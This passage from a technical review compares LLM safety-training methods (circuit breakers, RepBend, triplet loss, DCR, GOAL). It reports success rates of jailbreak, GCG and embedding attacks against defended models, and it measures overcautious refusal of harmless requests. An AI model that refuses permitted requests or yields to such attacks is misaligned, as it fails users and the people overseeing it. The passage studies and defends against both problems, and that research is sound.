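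The term $-\alpha\|h'-h\|$ can fall without limit, which is also the main weakness of gradient ascent. Its gradient with respect to $h'$ always has length $\alpha$, so the push is as strong after the vector has moved a distance of 1,000 as after a distance of 1. The other terms counteract this push only where the change affects safe text or the similarity between harmful vectors. The developer therefore has to choose when to stop training. Yousefpour and colleagues searched over the number of steps, learning rate, batch size, layers and three weights. They chose 300 steps for Mistral and 450 for Llama, and they acknowledge that results are sometimes sensitive to these choices.

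Their experiments include the most direct comparison with an output-level penalty, because they trained NPO on the same data. The table gives average attack success rates. Five tests used only the prompt, and three (GCG, prefilling and an embedding attack) gave the attacker more access. An embedding attack optimises the vectors that enter the model's first layer instead of choosing words, so it requires access to the model's weights.

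| Method | Llama, prompt only | Llama, more access | Mistral, prompt only | Mistral, more access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.1% | 67.2% | 46.5% | 84.2% |
| NPO | 1.1% | 26.5% | 1.2% | 13.6% |
| Circuit breakers, published models | 6.6% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| RepBend | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

NPO was the best defence against attacks that used only the prompt, but penalising the model's internal representations helped a great deal against attackers with more access. Yousefpour and colleagues attribute NPO's weakness against these attackers to its changing only the outputs. NPO achieved its low attack success rates partly by refusing too much. On Llama, it complied with 43% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, compared with 89% for RepBend.

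### The triplet loss

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, replaced these absolute pushes and pulls with comparisons between distances. They used the triplet loss, which comes from face recognition. There, the anchor might be a photograph of one person, the positive another photograph of the same person, and the negative a photograph of someone else. With a for the anchor, p for the positive, n for the negative and d for a distance, the loss is

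$$\mathcal{L}_{T}=\max\big(0,\;d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\big)$$

The margin m is how much farther from the anchor the negative must be than the positive. If the positive is at distance 3, the negative is at distance 5 and the margin is 4, the loss is 2. The loss is zero when the negative is at least 4 farther from the anchor than the positive, and it then no longer moves the representations.

For safety training, the loss has a harmful half and a benign half. Both use the average of the trained model's harmful vectors in the current batch, $\bar h'$, as a reference point:

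$$\mathcal{L}_{harm}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;d(h'_i,\bar h')-d(h'_i,h_i)+m_h\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{benign}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;d(b'_i,b_i)-d(b'_i,\bar h')+m_b\big)$$

In the harmful half, the anchor is the new vector for a harmful text, which the loss pulls towards the batch average and pushes away from the frozen model's vector for the same text. In the benign half, the anchor is the new vector for a harmless text, which the loss pulls towards the frozen model's vector for that text and pushes away from the harmful average.

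A two-dimensional example shows both halves of the loss. Suppose a harmful text had the vector (4, 0) in the frozen model and now has (1, 4), while the harmful average is (2, 4). The new vector is 1 from the average and 5 from its old position, so with a margin of 6 the loss is 1 − 5 + 6 = 2. A harmless text that has moved from (−2, 0) to (−2, 1) is 1 from its old position and 5 from the harmful average, so its loss is also 2. Training continues to widen the difference between the two distances for each text until it reaches 6.

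One training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of harmless and a batch of harmful prompt-response pairs.
2. It runs both batches through the frozen model and the trained model and records the internal vectors. The harmful ones come from layers 20 to 31.
3. It averages the trained model's harmful vectors to get $\bar h'$.
4. It computes the two triplet losses, and the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions on the harmless text.
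5. It adds the three terms and updates the trained model's LoRA weights:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{benign}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{harm}+\gamma\,D_{KL}$$

Simko and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.4 and γ to 0.9 and trained for 1,100 steps. The KL term matters because the triplet loss only compares distances. A harmless vector could drift from its old position and still satisfy the margin if it was far enough from the harmful average. The KL term penalises drift that changes the output.

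The printed algorithm is a better guide to implementing the loss than the separate formula for the benign half, which seems to contain a misprint. The formula measures the distance to the negative from a harmful vector instead of a harmless one, which contradicts the accompanying description.

The margins also affect what the loss measures. Simko and colleagues weighted L2 and cosine distance equally, with margins of 500 for harmless text and 1,500 for harmful text. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so L2 distance must account for almost all of a gap that large. The trained loss is therefore closer to RepBend's than the equal weights suggest. If training ends before the vectors reach the margin, the margin has no effect, and the number of steps still determines how far the vectors move.

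### How the earlier losses fit in

Circuit breakers and RepBend correspond to triplet losses with some of the distances left out:

| Method | Harmless text, old position | Harmless text, harmful average | Harmful text, harmful average | Harmful text, old position | Harmful margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | L2 | – | – | cosine | 1 |
| RepBend | L2 | – | cosine | L2 | unlimited |
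| Triplet loss | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | 1,500 |

For circuit breakers, the check takes one line. With no distance to the harmful average, cosine distance to the old position and a margin of 1, the harmful half becomes

$$\max\big(0,\;0-(1-\cos(h,h'))+1\big)=\max\big(0,\cos(h,h')\big)$$

which is the circuit-breaker term.

The argument for RepBend needs an extra step because its similarity term compares pairs of vectors rather than each vector with an average. Scale n vectors to length 1 and let R be the length of their average. The average cosine over all pairs is then $(nR^2-1)/(n-1)$, and the average cosine distance to the mean is $1-R$. Making the pairs more similar therefore always brings the vectors closer to their mean. Simko and colleagues call RepBend a special case on this basis, though the two terms favour the same arrangement with gradients of different sizes, since one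 depends on $R^2$ and the other on $R$. The margin must also be large enough that the maximum with zero never takes effect, because RepBend has no stopping point.

Only the full triplet loss has a term that separates new harmless vectors from new harmful ones. Later work uses the same kind of separation to reduce over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it at a middle layer, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) applies it at the final layer in a method called GOAL.

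### Adversarial hard negatives

Safety-trained models usually refuse plain harmful requests. A model's internal vectors on these requests may therefore differ from its vectors when an attack succeeds, and a loss that uses only vectors from plain requests could miss those from successful attacks. In contrastive learning, a hard negative is an example that is easily confused with the opposite class. Here, hard negatives are harmful vectors that resemble harmless ones.

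Simko and colleagues insert a small trainable module between two layers and train it to make harmful answers more likely. While the module is active, the model's vectors should be more like those of a model under attack. In training, 30% of the harmful vectors are produced this way, and the rest come from ordinary harmful text. A new module is regularly trained at another randomly chosen layer, so that the defence has to work against more than one kind of disturbance. The extra training takes up to 12 hours on one high-end GPU for Llama 3 8B.

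### Results under attack

Simko and colleagues tested the Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained on 10,000 harmless samples from UltraChat, a collection of conversations, and 10,000 harmful ones from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two public safety datasets. Training and testing took about 2,000 GPU hours in total. For circuit breakers and RepBend, they used the original teams' published models.

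They ran GCG and a later variant, REINFORCE-GCG, on 80 harmful requests. They ran the embedding attack on 41 requests, using six settings for each, and counted the most harmful of the six answers. Two automatic judges scored the answers. The HarmBench judge gives a yes or no. The StrongREJECT judge gives a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a successful attack. The table shows the results for Llama.

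| Method | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench | REINFORCE-GCG, StrongREJECT | Embedding, HarmBench | Embedding, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 6.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

In their introduction, Simko and colleagues claim that the method lowers the success rate of embedding attacks from 29% to 5% and of REINFORCE-GCG from 14% to 0%. The 29% and 14% are the rates for circuit breakers, not for the undefended model. No single version of the method had both results. The 5% is for the version with hard negatives, judged by StrongREJECT, and the 0% is for the version without them, judged by HarmBench.

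The judges' results differ most for embedding attacks. HarmBench classified at least 66% of these attacks as successful against each defence. Simko and colleagues explain that HarmBench tends to classify an answer by its opening, even if the rest is incoherent. An answer that begins "Sure, here is" and then becomes incoherent can therefore count as harmful under HarmBench but not under StrongREJECT. If this explanation is right, StrongREJECT is better at measuring whether an attacker gets something useful, but HarmBench's figures still suggest that the attacks usually got the defended models to start complying.

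The small samples leave some of the ranking uncertain. Under StrongREJECT, embedding attacks succeeded on 12 of 41 requests with circuit breakers, 5 with the triplet loss and 2 with hard negatives. The difference between 12 and 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 5 and 2 could be. Zero successes in 80 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

Trying several settings made the embedding attack much stronger. Against circuit breakers, a single setting succeeded 7% of the time on average under StrongREJECT, while the best of six succeeded 29% of the time. Against RepBend, the figures were 9% and 39%. A test with only one setting could have reversed the ranking of these two defences. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more settings would presumably also raise the attack's success rate against the triplet loss.

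On Mistral, the triplet loss was only slightly better than circuit breakers when scored with StrongREJECT. Embedding attacks succeeded 34.2% of the time with the triplet loss and 41.5% with circuit breakers, a difference of three requests. When scored with HarmBench, the triplet loss did worse, at 97.6% compared with 85.4%. Simko and colleagues kept the settings they had used for Llama, so better tuning might help.

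An independent test had already cast doubt on the circuit-breaker results. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) showed that a modified embedding attack completely overcame the published models, and concluded that the original robustness claims may be overestimated. The original paper describes such attacks as unrealistically strong for language models. That objection is reasonable when people can reach a model only through a company's service, since they can't supply their own embedding vectors, but it is weaker when anyone can download the weights.

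### Which parts of the loss helped

Simko and colleagues also removed parts of the triplet loss and repeated the tests on Llama. With only the terms that resemble circuit breakers, embedding attacks succeeded on 9 of 41 requests under StrongREJECT. Adding the pull towards the harmful average reduced this to 3. Adding the separation of harmless from harmful vectors, the new element in the full loss, raised it to 5. Against GCG, the separation lowered the success rate under HarmBench from 1.4% to 0%. These differences are too small to show that the separation helps.

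The version with 3 successes is essentially RepBend with a margin and a mixed distance, and the published RepBend model had 16 successes. The difference supports using a margin, although the two models also differed in other training settings.

Another experiment tested the idea behind all three methods more directly. The researchers rewrote 159 harmful exchanges in random capitals and in five other languages. For each exchange, they divided how far training had moved each rewritten version's vector by how far it had moved the original's, and kept the lowest ratio. A lowest ratio of 1 would mean that every rewritten version had moved at least as far as the original. With L2 distance, the average was 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for the triplet loss, so the change carried over to the rewritten versions, but not fully. The ratio measures only movement, not whether the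 model's answers to the rewritten requests were safe.

### General capability

The triplet loss left Llama's general capability almost unchanged. The table covers school maths (GSM8K), broad knowledge (MMLU) and written answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Method | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.4% | 63.7% | 46.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 75.4% | 63.6% | 48.2% |
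| RepBend | 49.1% | 60.3% | 2.1% |
| Triplet loss | 74.3% | 63.9% | 45.7% |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 74.9% | 63.4% | 44.6% |

Simko and colleagues found that RepBend lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 26 points, a much larger drop than its developers' results suggest. In the developers' own tests, reported by Yousefpour and colleagues, Llama's average over eight capability benchmarks, including GSM8K, fell only from 67.1 to 65.9. A 26-point drop on GSM8K alone would have lowered that average by more than 3 points. The two teams may have formatted the test questions differently, and a model with badly distorted representations could be sensitive to that. On Mistral, Simko and colleagues found no such drop, with the model scoring 42.2% on GSM8K after RepBend and 41.8% before.

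### Data compared with output-level penalties

These methods used more data than most of the output-level penalties. The triplet loss used 10,000 harmful samples, compared with at most 1,000 in the main tests of the distance penalty and 400 for DOOR. Circuit breakers used far fewer than the triplet loss, since 150 steps with a batch size of 16 can draw at most 2,400 examples of each kind.

The researchers used the larger numbers of examples, but the losses may not require that many. A fair comparison would train models with a representation loss and with an output-level penalty on the same 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It compares DPO with methods that adjust internal vectors while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. DPO was the strongest overall and improved with more data. The best of the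 other methods matched or beat it in some settings with few, carefully filtered examples. Losses that train the representations could behave differently.

Like TA-SFT, circuit breakers and the triplet loss can use harmful text that an unsafe model easily generates, and they don't need a matching refusal for each example. But their experiments started from Instruct models, whereas Lu and colleagues started from base models. Mistral's Instruct version is a useful intermediate case because it had little resistance to harmful requests. Circuit breakers reduced its compliance with undisguised ones from 57.8% to 4.9%, so the method doesn't depend on a model that already refuses reliably, although the lower rate doesn't mean that Mistral learned to refuse.

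### Nonsense in place of a refusal

Any vector at right angles to the old harmful one minimises the circuit-breaker loss, whatever text it leads to. Llama 3 8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to any one of them, and all of them give the same loss. Zou and colleagues accept either refusals or incoherent text as an outcome. The triplet loss has a positive example, but it is only the average of the model's new harmful vectors, which could represent a refusal, a warning or gibberish.

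If a request is harmful, a nonsensical reply at least denies the attacker an answer. Nonsense does more harm when a defence mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, because the user gets no explanation and may not realise what went wrong. Simko and colleagues show two school maths problems on which the RepBend model began sensibly and then produced meaningless fragments. One involves a hunter killing wolves and cougars, which could resemble violent text, but the other only involves counting insects in a garden. Simko and colleagues warn that their own method could fail in the same way.

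Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect the change in the internal vectors, then stopping the answer and telling the user that the request appears harmful. This would make the result more usable, but it adds another component that can make mistakes, and a harmless question that triggers the change would still go unanswered.

RepBend addresses the problem in its loss function. Its similarity term includes refusals of harmful requests, and another term holds the vectors for refusals in place. Together, these terms should draw the vectors for harmful answers towards those for refusals. In an example from Yousefpour and colleagues, the model uses a normal sentence to refuse a request for a deceptive email. When they forced it to begin complying, it produced random tokens, and they acknowledge that gibberish remains possible.

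The triplet loss could use refusals more directly by replacing the average harmful vector in its harmful half with the average vector of real refusals. This would again require examples of refusals, but a small number might be enough because the loss would use only their average. Simko and colleagues leave other choices of the positive example to future work, as Zou and colleagues did with redirecting harmful vectors towards a refusal.

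## Refusals of harmless requests and damage to language ability

A penalty on harmful responses can make a model refuse harmless requests, even when its training data contains no refusals. Researchers often measure this with XSTest, a hand-written test set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words or phrases. One of the harmless prompts is "Where can I shoot a photo?"

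Bianchi and colleagues added refusals to Alpaca and tested their models on 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. Models trained on too many safety examples refused questions like "How can I kill weeds?". They called this exaggerated safety and suggested that lexical overfitting caused it. A model that sees "kill" mainly in requests it learns to refuse may learn to refuse whenever the word appears. If so, a method that trains without refusals might avoid the problem.

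### One curve for three methods

Lu and colleagues tested this with XSTest on their four base models. They compared the distance penalty and NLCL, which use no refusals, with STL, which does use them. For several points during training, they plotted each model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts against its safety.

Early in training, the models rarely refused harmless prompts, but they weren't safe. As they became safer, they refused more harmless prompts. This relationship was roughly the same for all three methods and similar across all four base models. At a given level of safety, models trained without refusals were therefore about as overcautious as models trained with them.

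This is good evidence that over-refusal can occur without refusal examples. When Bianchi and colleagues added more refusals, their models became both safer and more cautious, so either the refusals or the higher level of safety could have caused the extra caution. The shared curve suggests that the higher level of safety was responsible.

Lu and colleagues go further and deny that safe responses in the training data cause over-refusal, but their experiment doesn't rule this out. Refusals could cause over-refusal in STL while the penalty causes it in TA-SFT. A more direct test would add refusals to TA-SFT and compare the models at equal safety. The ordinary data may also contain a few refusals, since another language model wrote Alpaca's answers, and Lu and colleagues don't mention checking for them.

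The shared curve could also hide modest differences between methods, because with 250 prompts a refusal rate of 20% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

### How a penalty spreads caution

As the four-token example showed, a penalty can shift some probability from compliance to refusal. The same weights produce the answers to harmless prompts, so an update for one prompt changes the answers to others.

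*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, on which Lu was first author, studies this spillover in SFT on refusals. For a small training step on prompt x with response y, the change in the model's log-probabilities for the first token of its answer to another prompt x′ is approximately

$$\Delta\log Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

where η is the step size. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores on the training prompt. K measures how far a weight change that affects the scores for x also affects those for x′, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

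The loss function enters this equation only through G, which raises the score of a token such as "Sorry" in SFT on refusals and lowers the score of a token such as "Sure" under a penalty. K depends on the model and the two prompts. This suggests why methods that train on refusals and methods that don't could have similar side effects, although the experiments in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cover only SFT on refusals.

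Suppose a model complies with 95% of harmful prompts, 95% of harmless lookalikes and 95% of ordinary prompts. Training then lowers compliance with the harmful prompts to 5%, a fall of about 6 in the log-odds of complying. If 80% of this change carries over to the lookalikes, compliance with them falls to about 14%. If only 40% carries over, it falls to about 65%. If 10% carries over to ordinary prompts, compliance with them falls only to about 92%. The SFT loss on ordinary data can correct much of the remaining change for ordinary prompts, but it protects the lookalikes less because that data contains few of them.

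The researchers estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and lookalikes was high from the start and stayed fairly stable during SFT. They also tracked the total probability of a fixed list of refusals on three example prompts. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training even for a question about how hurricanes form.

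### The attempt to teach the difference

If models refuse because of alarming words, training them on harmless requests that contain those words should reduce refusals. Lu and colleagues extracted such words from their 1,000 harmful prompts and generated five harmless prompts for each word, 3,335 in total. Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available model without safety training, answered almost all of them. Lu and colleagues then added the prompts and answers to the TA-SFT data and trained Llama 7B again.

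With both the distance penalty and NLCL, the model was less safe than without the added data. Raising λ didn't restore the lost safety, and the model began to give non-English answers, which Lu and colleagues hadn't seen in their earlier experiments. They report only safety scores and examples of these answers, so it isn't clear whether the added data reduced over-refusal.

Lu and colleagues attribute the damage to language ability to machine-written training data, citing research in which training on generated text made models forget. This seems unlikely to be the main cause, because their 20,000 ordinary answers from Alpaca were also machine-written, and the models trained on them did well on AlpacaEval.

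Conflicting updates explain the loss of safety better. If harmful prompts and lookalikes have similar effects on the weights, training on either one also changes how the model responds to the other, so training it to answer lookalikes makes it more willing to answer harmful prompts. There were more than three times as many lookalikes as harmful examples, and an average batch of 96 would have contained about 13 lookalikes that trained the model to comply and 4 harmful examples that trained it not to.

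Later experiments with fewer lookalikes fit this explanation. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, adding 250 answered XSTest prompts to data with 1,000 refusals changed the share of safe answers by −2 to +5 points on three models. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* reports that SFT on 200 refusals, 200 ordinary answers and 100 answered lookalikes, all written by GPT-4o, left Llama 2 7B Chat's safety on the JailbreakBench test at 96%. Training on machine-written answers to lookalikes therefore doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe. But both experiments also trained on refusals, and the second started from a model with safety training, so the ratio of lookalikes to harmful examples may not be the only reason for the different outcome.

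Some of the 3,335 prompts could also have been harmful. Lu and colleagues don't describe checking them manually, and a model without safety training would have answered harmful prompts as readily as harmless ones.

The non-English answers appeared as λ increased, so the most likely cause is too strong a penalty. The distance penalty favours dissimilar tokens, which may have contributed, but this can't be the whole explanation because NLCL doesn't use embeddings and led to the same problem. Training with the same high λ but without the Mixtral data would show whether the added data played any part. Replacing Mixtral's answers with human-written ones would test Lu and colleagues' preferred explanation.

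### Separating the prompts before safety training

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), which adds a short stage before safety training. This stage trains the model to separate harmless lookalikes from harmful prompts, not to answer the lookalikes. It uses 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF. A contrastive loss at a middle layer pulls the internal representations of prompts from the same group together and pushes the two groups apart, while the later layers stay frozen. Ordinary SFT follows, with 20,000 Alpaca pairs and 1,000 refusals.

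The table compares this with SFT alone and with SFT that includes the XSTest prompts as answered examples. The PHTest and OKTest columns give the share of harmless prompts that look harmful, none of which DCR trained on, that each model answered. The last column gives the share of 938 harmful prompts that each model answered safely.

| Model | Training | PHTest | OKTest | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
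| Qwen2.5 1.5B | SFT with refusals | 75% | 75% | 72% |
| | The same with answered lookalikes | 75% | 76% | 77% |
| | DCR, then SFT with refusals | 86% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT with refusals | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| | The same with answered lookalikes | 83% | 85% | 95% |
| | DCR, then SFT with refusals | 91% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT with refusals | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| | The same with answered lookalikes | 85% | 87% | 91% |
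| | DCR, then SFT with refusals | 90% | 92% | 91% |

Training on answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones barely helped on these tests. DCR raised compliance on all three models and lowered safety by at most two points, so the trade-off between compliance and safety on the shared curve is not fixed. DCR's 93% to 98% compliance on XSTest is less informative, because its contrastive stage used those same prompts for training.

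The extra stage took less than a minute, but it reduced some abilities. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 45% to 39%, and GPT-4o mini preferred the model's answers to those of the SFT model only 46% of the time. Training Qwen2.5 1.5B for five passes through the contrastive data instead of three did more damage, lowering its preference rate from 51.8% to 44.3%.

The theory behind DCR is weaker than the results. The researchers' proof that pushing the two groups' representations apart lowers K uses an inequality in the wrong direction at one step. The resulting bound can be negative, which is impossible for a limit on the size of K. They measured a large fall in K after the contrastive stage, but the lookalikes in that measurement came from XSTest, which was used in training.

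### GOAL: removing the refusal direction

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (October 2026) modifies both the gradient updates and the model's representations. Its method, Gradient Orthogonalization with Contrastive Learning (GOAL), fine-tunes chat models that already refuse harmful requests. It trains them on the 500 GPT-4o answers described above, in which the 100 lookalikes are prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly.

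Before training, the program computes the gradient of the SFT loss for each of the 200 refusals. Each gradient is a long vector with one number per trainable weight. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, then gives the k directions that account for most of their combined squared length. GOAL keeps k = 10. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $V_k$, the part of any gradient g that lies along them is

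$$Pg,\qquad P=V_kV_k^{\top}$$

During training, GOAL subtracts this part from the gradient of each over-refused example and leaves the gradients of harmful and ordinary examples unchanged:

$$\tilde g_i=g_i-Pg_i$$

With only two weights and a refusal direction of (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The shortened gradient still lowers the loss on that example, but more slowly.

It may seem odd to remove part of an update that teaches the model to be helpful. But a helpful answer and a refusal to the same prompt also have a lot in common, and some changes that make the first more likely raise the second even more. Let $g_h$ be the gradient for the helpful answer and $g_r$ the gradient for a refusal. Training uses only $g_h$. The projection changes how far one step shifts the log-probability of the refusal relative to the helpful answer by approximately

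$$\eta a\big(\|Pg_h\|^2-\langle Pg_r,Pg_h\rangle\big)$$

where a is the example's share of the batch and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The projection makes a refusal less likely when this number is negative. The researchers found that this was so for 70% to 76% of the over-refused prompts they checked. For most of the others, the formula implies that the projection makes a refusal slightly more likely than plain SFT would.

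GOAL doesn't weaken the updates from harmful examples, even though those updates spread refusal to harmless prompts. Weakening them risks making the model less safe. In plain SFT, halving the weight of the harmful examples lowered the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench from 96% to 86%.

### The contrastive loss and its memory

The second part of GOAL separates harmful from over-refused prompts at the last layer because that layer directly determines the next token. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a simple classifier separated the two groups best at layer 13, scoring 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By layer 29 the score had fallen to 0.68.

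Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between prompt i's last-token vector and a stored vector j. $\mathcal{P}_i$ holds the stored vectors from the same group and $\mathcal{N}_i$ those from the other group. With N for the number of harmful and over-refused prompts in the batch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{cont}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big[1+\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}e^{\gamma\alpha^n_{ij}(s_{ij}-m)}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{P}_i}e^{-\gamma\alpha^p_{ij}(s_{ij}-1+m)}\Big]$$

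$$\alpha^n_{ij}=\max(0,\,s_{ij}+m),\qquad\alpha^p_{ij}=\max(0,\,1+m-s_{ij})$$

The margin m is 0.25, so the target similarity is above 0.75 within a group and below 0.25 between groups. The weights α concentrate training on the pairs furthest from these targets. With the scale γ set to 80, the exponent for a harmful and an over-refused prompt with similarity 0.5 is 80 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 15, but for a pair with similarity 0.3 it is only 2.2. Unlike the triplet loss, this loss doesn't compare the vectors with those of a frozen model.

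GOAL updates the weights after every four examples, so a batch may contain no harmful or no over-refused prompt to compare with. It therefore stores vectors in a memory bank with two queues, one for each group. Each queue holds the most recent vectors from its group, up to 64. The separate queues keep the comparison balanced even though the data contains twice as many harmful prompts as over-refused ones.

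The full update combines the average gradient after projection with the gradient of the contrastive loss:

$$g_{GOAL}=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\tilde g_i+0.1\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{cont}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, and $\tilde g_i$ equals $g_i$ for harmful and ordinary examples. Training changes only the LoRA weights in a block of middle layers (layers 12 to 22 in Llama 2 7B Chat).

### What GOAL achieved

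The main tests used Gemma 7B and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The first four result columns show how often the model answered harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the last shows how often it gave safe answers to JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts. None of the training data came from OKTest or CoCoNot. ACTOR is an earlier method that retrains one layer to weaken the internal signals that trigger refusals.

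| Training | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest | CoCoNot | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 96% |
| SFT on the same data | 89.8% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 96% |
| DCR | 90.7% | 73.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 94% |
| ACTOR | 93.3% | 74.9% | 93.3% | 85.2% | 95% |
| Projection only | 92.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 88.9% | 95% |
| Contrastive loss only | 90.7% | 69.0% | 93.7% | 88.4% | 96% |
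| GOAL | 95.1% | 77.0% | 97.0% | 90.2% | 96% |

The largest improvement came from the data. On OR-Bench-Hard, plain SFT raised compliance by about 40 points, and GOAL added another 11. The two parts of GOAL worked better together than separately.

Among the other models, Gemma answered 92.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts with GOAL, against 80.9% with plain SFT, and Llama 2 13B answered 92.9%, against 89.8%. Safety on JailbreakBench was 97% for both models. The newer Qwen3 8B, which already answered 96.0% of the XSTest prompts, reached 98.7% with GOAL and 96.9% with SFT. General ability stayed close to that of the original models.

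When training was repeated with five random seeds, GOAL was significantly better than ACTOR in 13 of 15 comparisons. The extra compliance also seems useful to people. Three annotators rated answers to 200 harmless prompts without knowing which method had produced them. They found 76.0% of GOAL's answers both compliant and of good quality, compared with 70.0% for ACTOR and 66.5% for SFT.

The evidence that the refusal direction itself matters is less clear. As a control, the researchers removed ten random directions instead, and XSTest compliance was 84.9%, compared with 89.8% for plain SFT. They take this as evidence that the choice of directions matters. But LoRA at their settings trains more than a million weights in this model, so ten random directions should contain less than 0.001% of a gradient's squared length, and removing them should have changed almost nothing. Results for plain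 SFT varied by less than one point between seeds, so a fall of five points suggests that the control differed from SFT in some other way.

Nobody appears to have combined GOAL or DCR with a penalty on harmful responses. DCR would be simple to try, because its contrastive stage comes before safety training and doesn't depend on the loss used afterward. For GOAL, a developer could compute the directions from the penalty's gradients instead of from refusals. Either combination would need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. GOAL would also need answers to those prompts, but it used only 100 examples, few enough for people to write.

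## The weight of the penalty and later fine-tuning

The penalty weight λ sets the trade-off between the SFT loss and the penalty. At a minimum of the combined loss, a tiny change to the model that lowers the penalty by some amount raises the SFT loss by λ times that amount. With λ at 9, training keeps moving away from the harmful examples as long as each unit cut from the penalty raises the SFT loss by less than nine units. With λ at 0.5, the limit is half a unit, so training stops much sooner.

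### The tuned weights in TA-SFT

Lu and colleagues tuned λ separately for every model and every amount of harmful data. The table gives their λ values for the distance penalty, followed in brackets by λ multiplied by the number of harmful examples.

| Harmful examples | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.83 (830) | 0.70 (700) | 0.50 (500) | 0.49 (490) |
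| 500 | 1.70 (850) | 0.99 (495) | 0.60 (300) | 0.78 (390) |
| 300 | 4.00 (1,200) | 2.20 (660) | 1.05 (315) | 1.30 (390) |
| 100 | 9.00 (900) | 7.10 (710) | 3.10 (310) | 3.80 (380) |

The weights rise by a factor of 6 to 11 as the data shrinks tenfold, so the total weight (the weight times the number of examples) stays within a fairly narrow range for each model. On Llama 7B, 100 examples at a weight of 9.00 had about the same total weight as 1,000 examples at 0.83.

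This reading depends on how the code averages the penalty. The printed formula averages it over the harmful pairs in a batch of 96, so a batch with five harmful pairs has no more penalty weight than a batch with one. With 1,000 examples, nearly every batch contains a harmful pair, but with 100 only about 38% do. If the code follows the formula, the total weight for Llama 7B (λ times the number of batches with a penalty in one pass through the data) quadruples from about 180 with 1,000 examples to about 720 with 100. If the code instead averages within micro-batches of three, harmful pairs seldom share a micro-batch, and the totals are about 790 and 900. The steady products in the table suggest that the code averages within micro-batches, though they don't prove it.

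Either way, the model got more than a tenth of the safety training from a tenth of the examples, because the penalty made much heavier use of each one. The claim that 100 harmful examples are enough is about how many different harmful texts the model needs. Harmful text is easy to generate, so using fewer examples mostly saves time checking them, and one person can read 100 in an afternoon.

A higher weight doesn't explain the result on its own. Lu and colleagues also raised the weight of NLCL, from 5.5 to 55 on Llama 13B and from 2.4 to 25 on Mistral. The weight multiplied by the number of examples barely changed, yet both models became far more harmful with 100 examples. So each text was more effective with the distance penalty than with NLCL, even with both weights adjusted.

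The count of 100 examples also excludes the data needed to search for λ. Lu and colleagues don't name the data for their grid search, but any such search has to measure harm on some set of prompts. If that set had a few hundred, the developer needed several times more harmful prompts than the training data contained. Copying a published value doesn't reliably work, since with 100 examples the best weight was 9.00 for one model and 3.10 for another of similar size. Scaling the weight inversely with the number of examples might help. Multiplying each model's weight at 1,000 examples by ten gives 8.3, 7.0, 5.0 and 4.9 for 100 examples, compared with tuned values of 9.0, 7.1, 3.1 and 3.8.

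### A bound on what safety costs

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed a related loss. It adds λ times the SFT loss on safe responses to the SFT loss on task data. Let $G_{task}$ be the amount by which the trained model's task loss exceeds the lowest possible one. Their bound is

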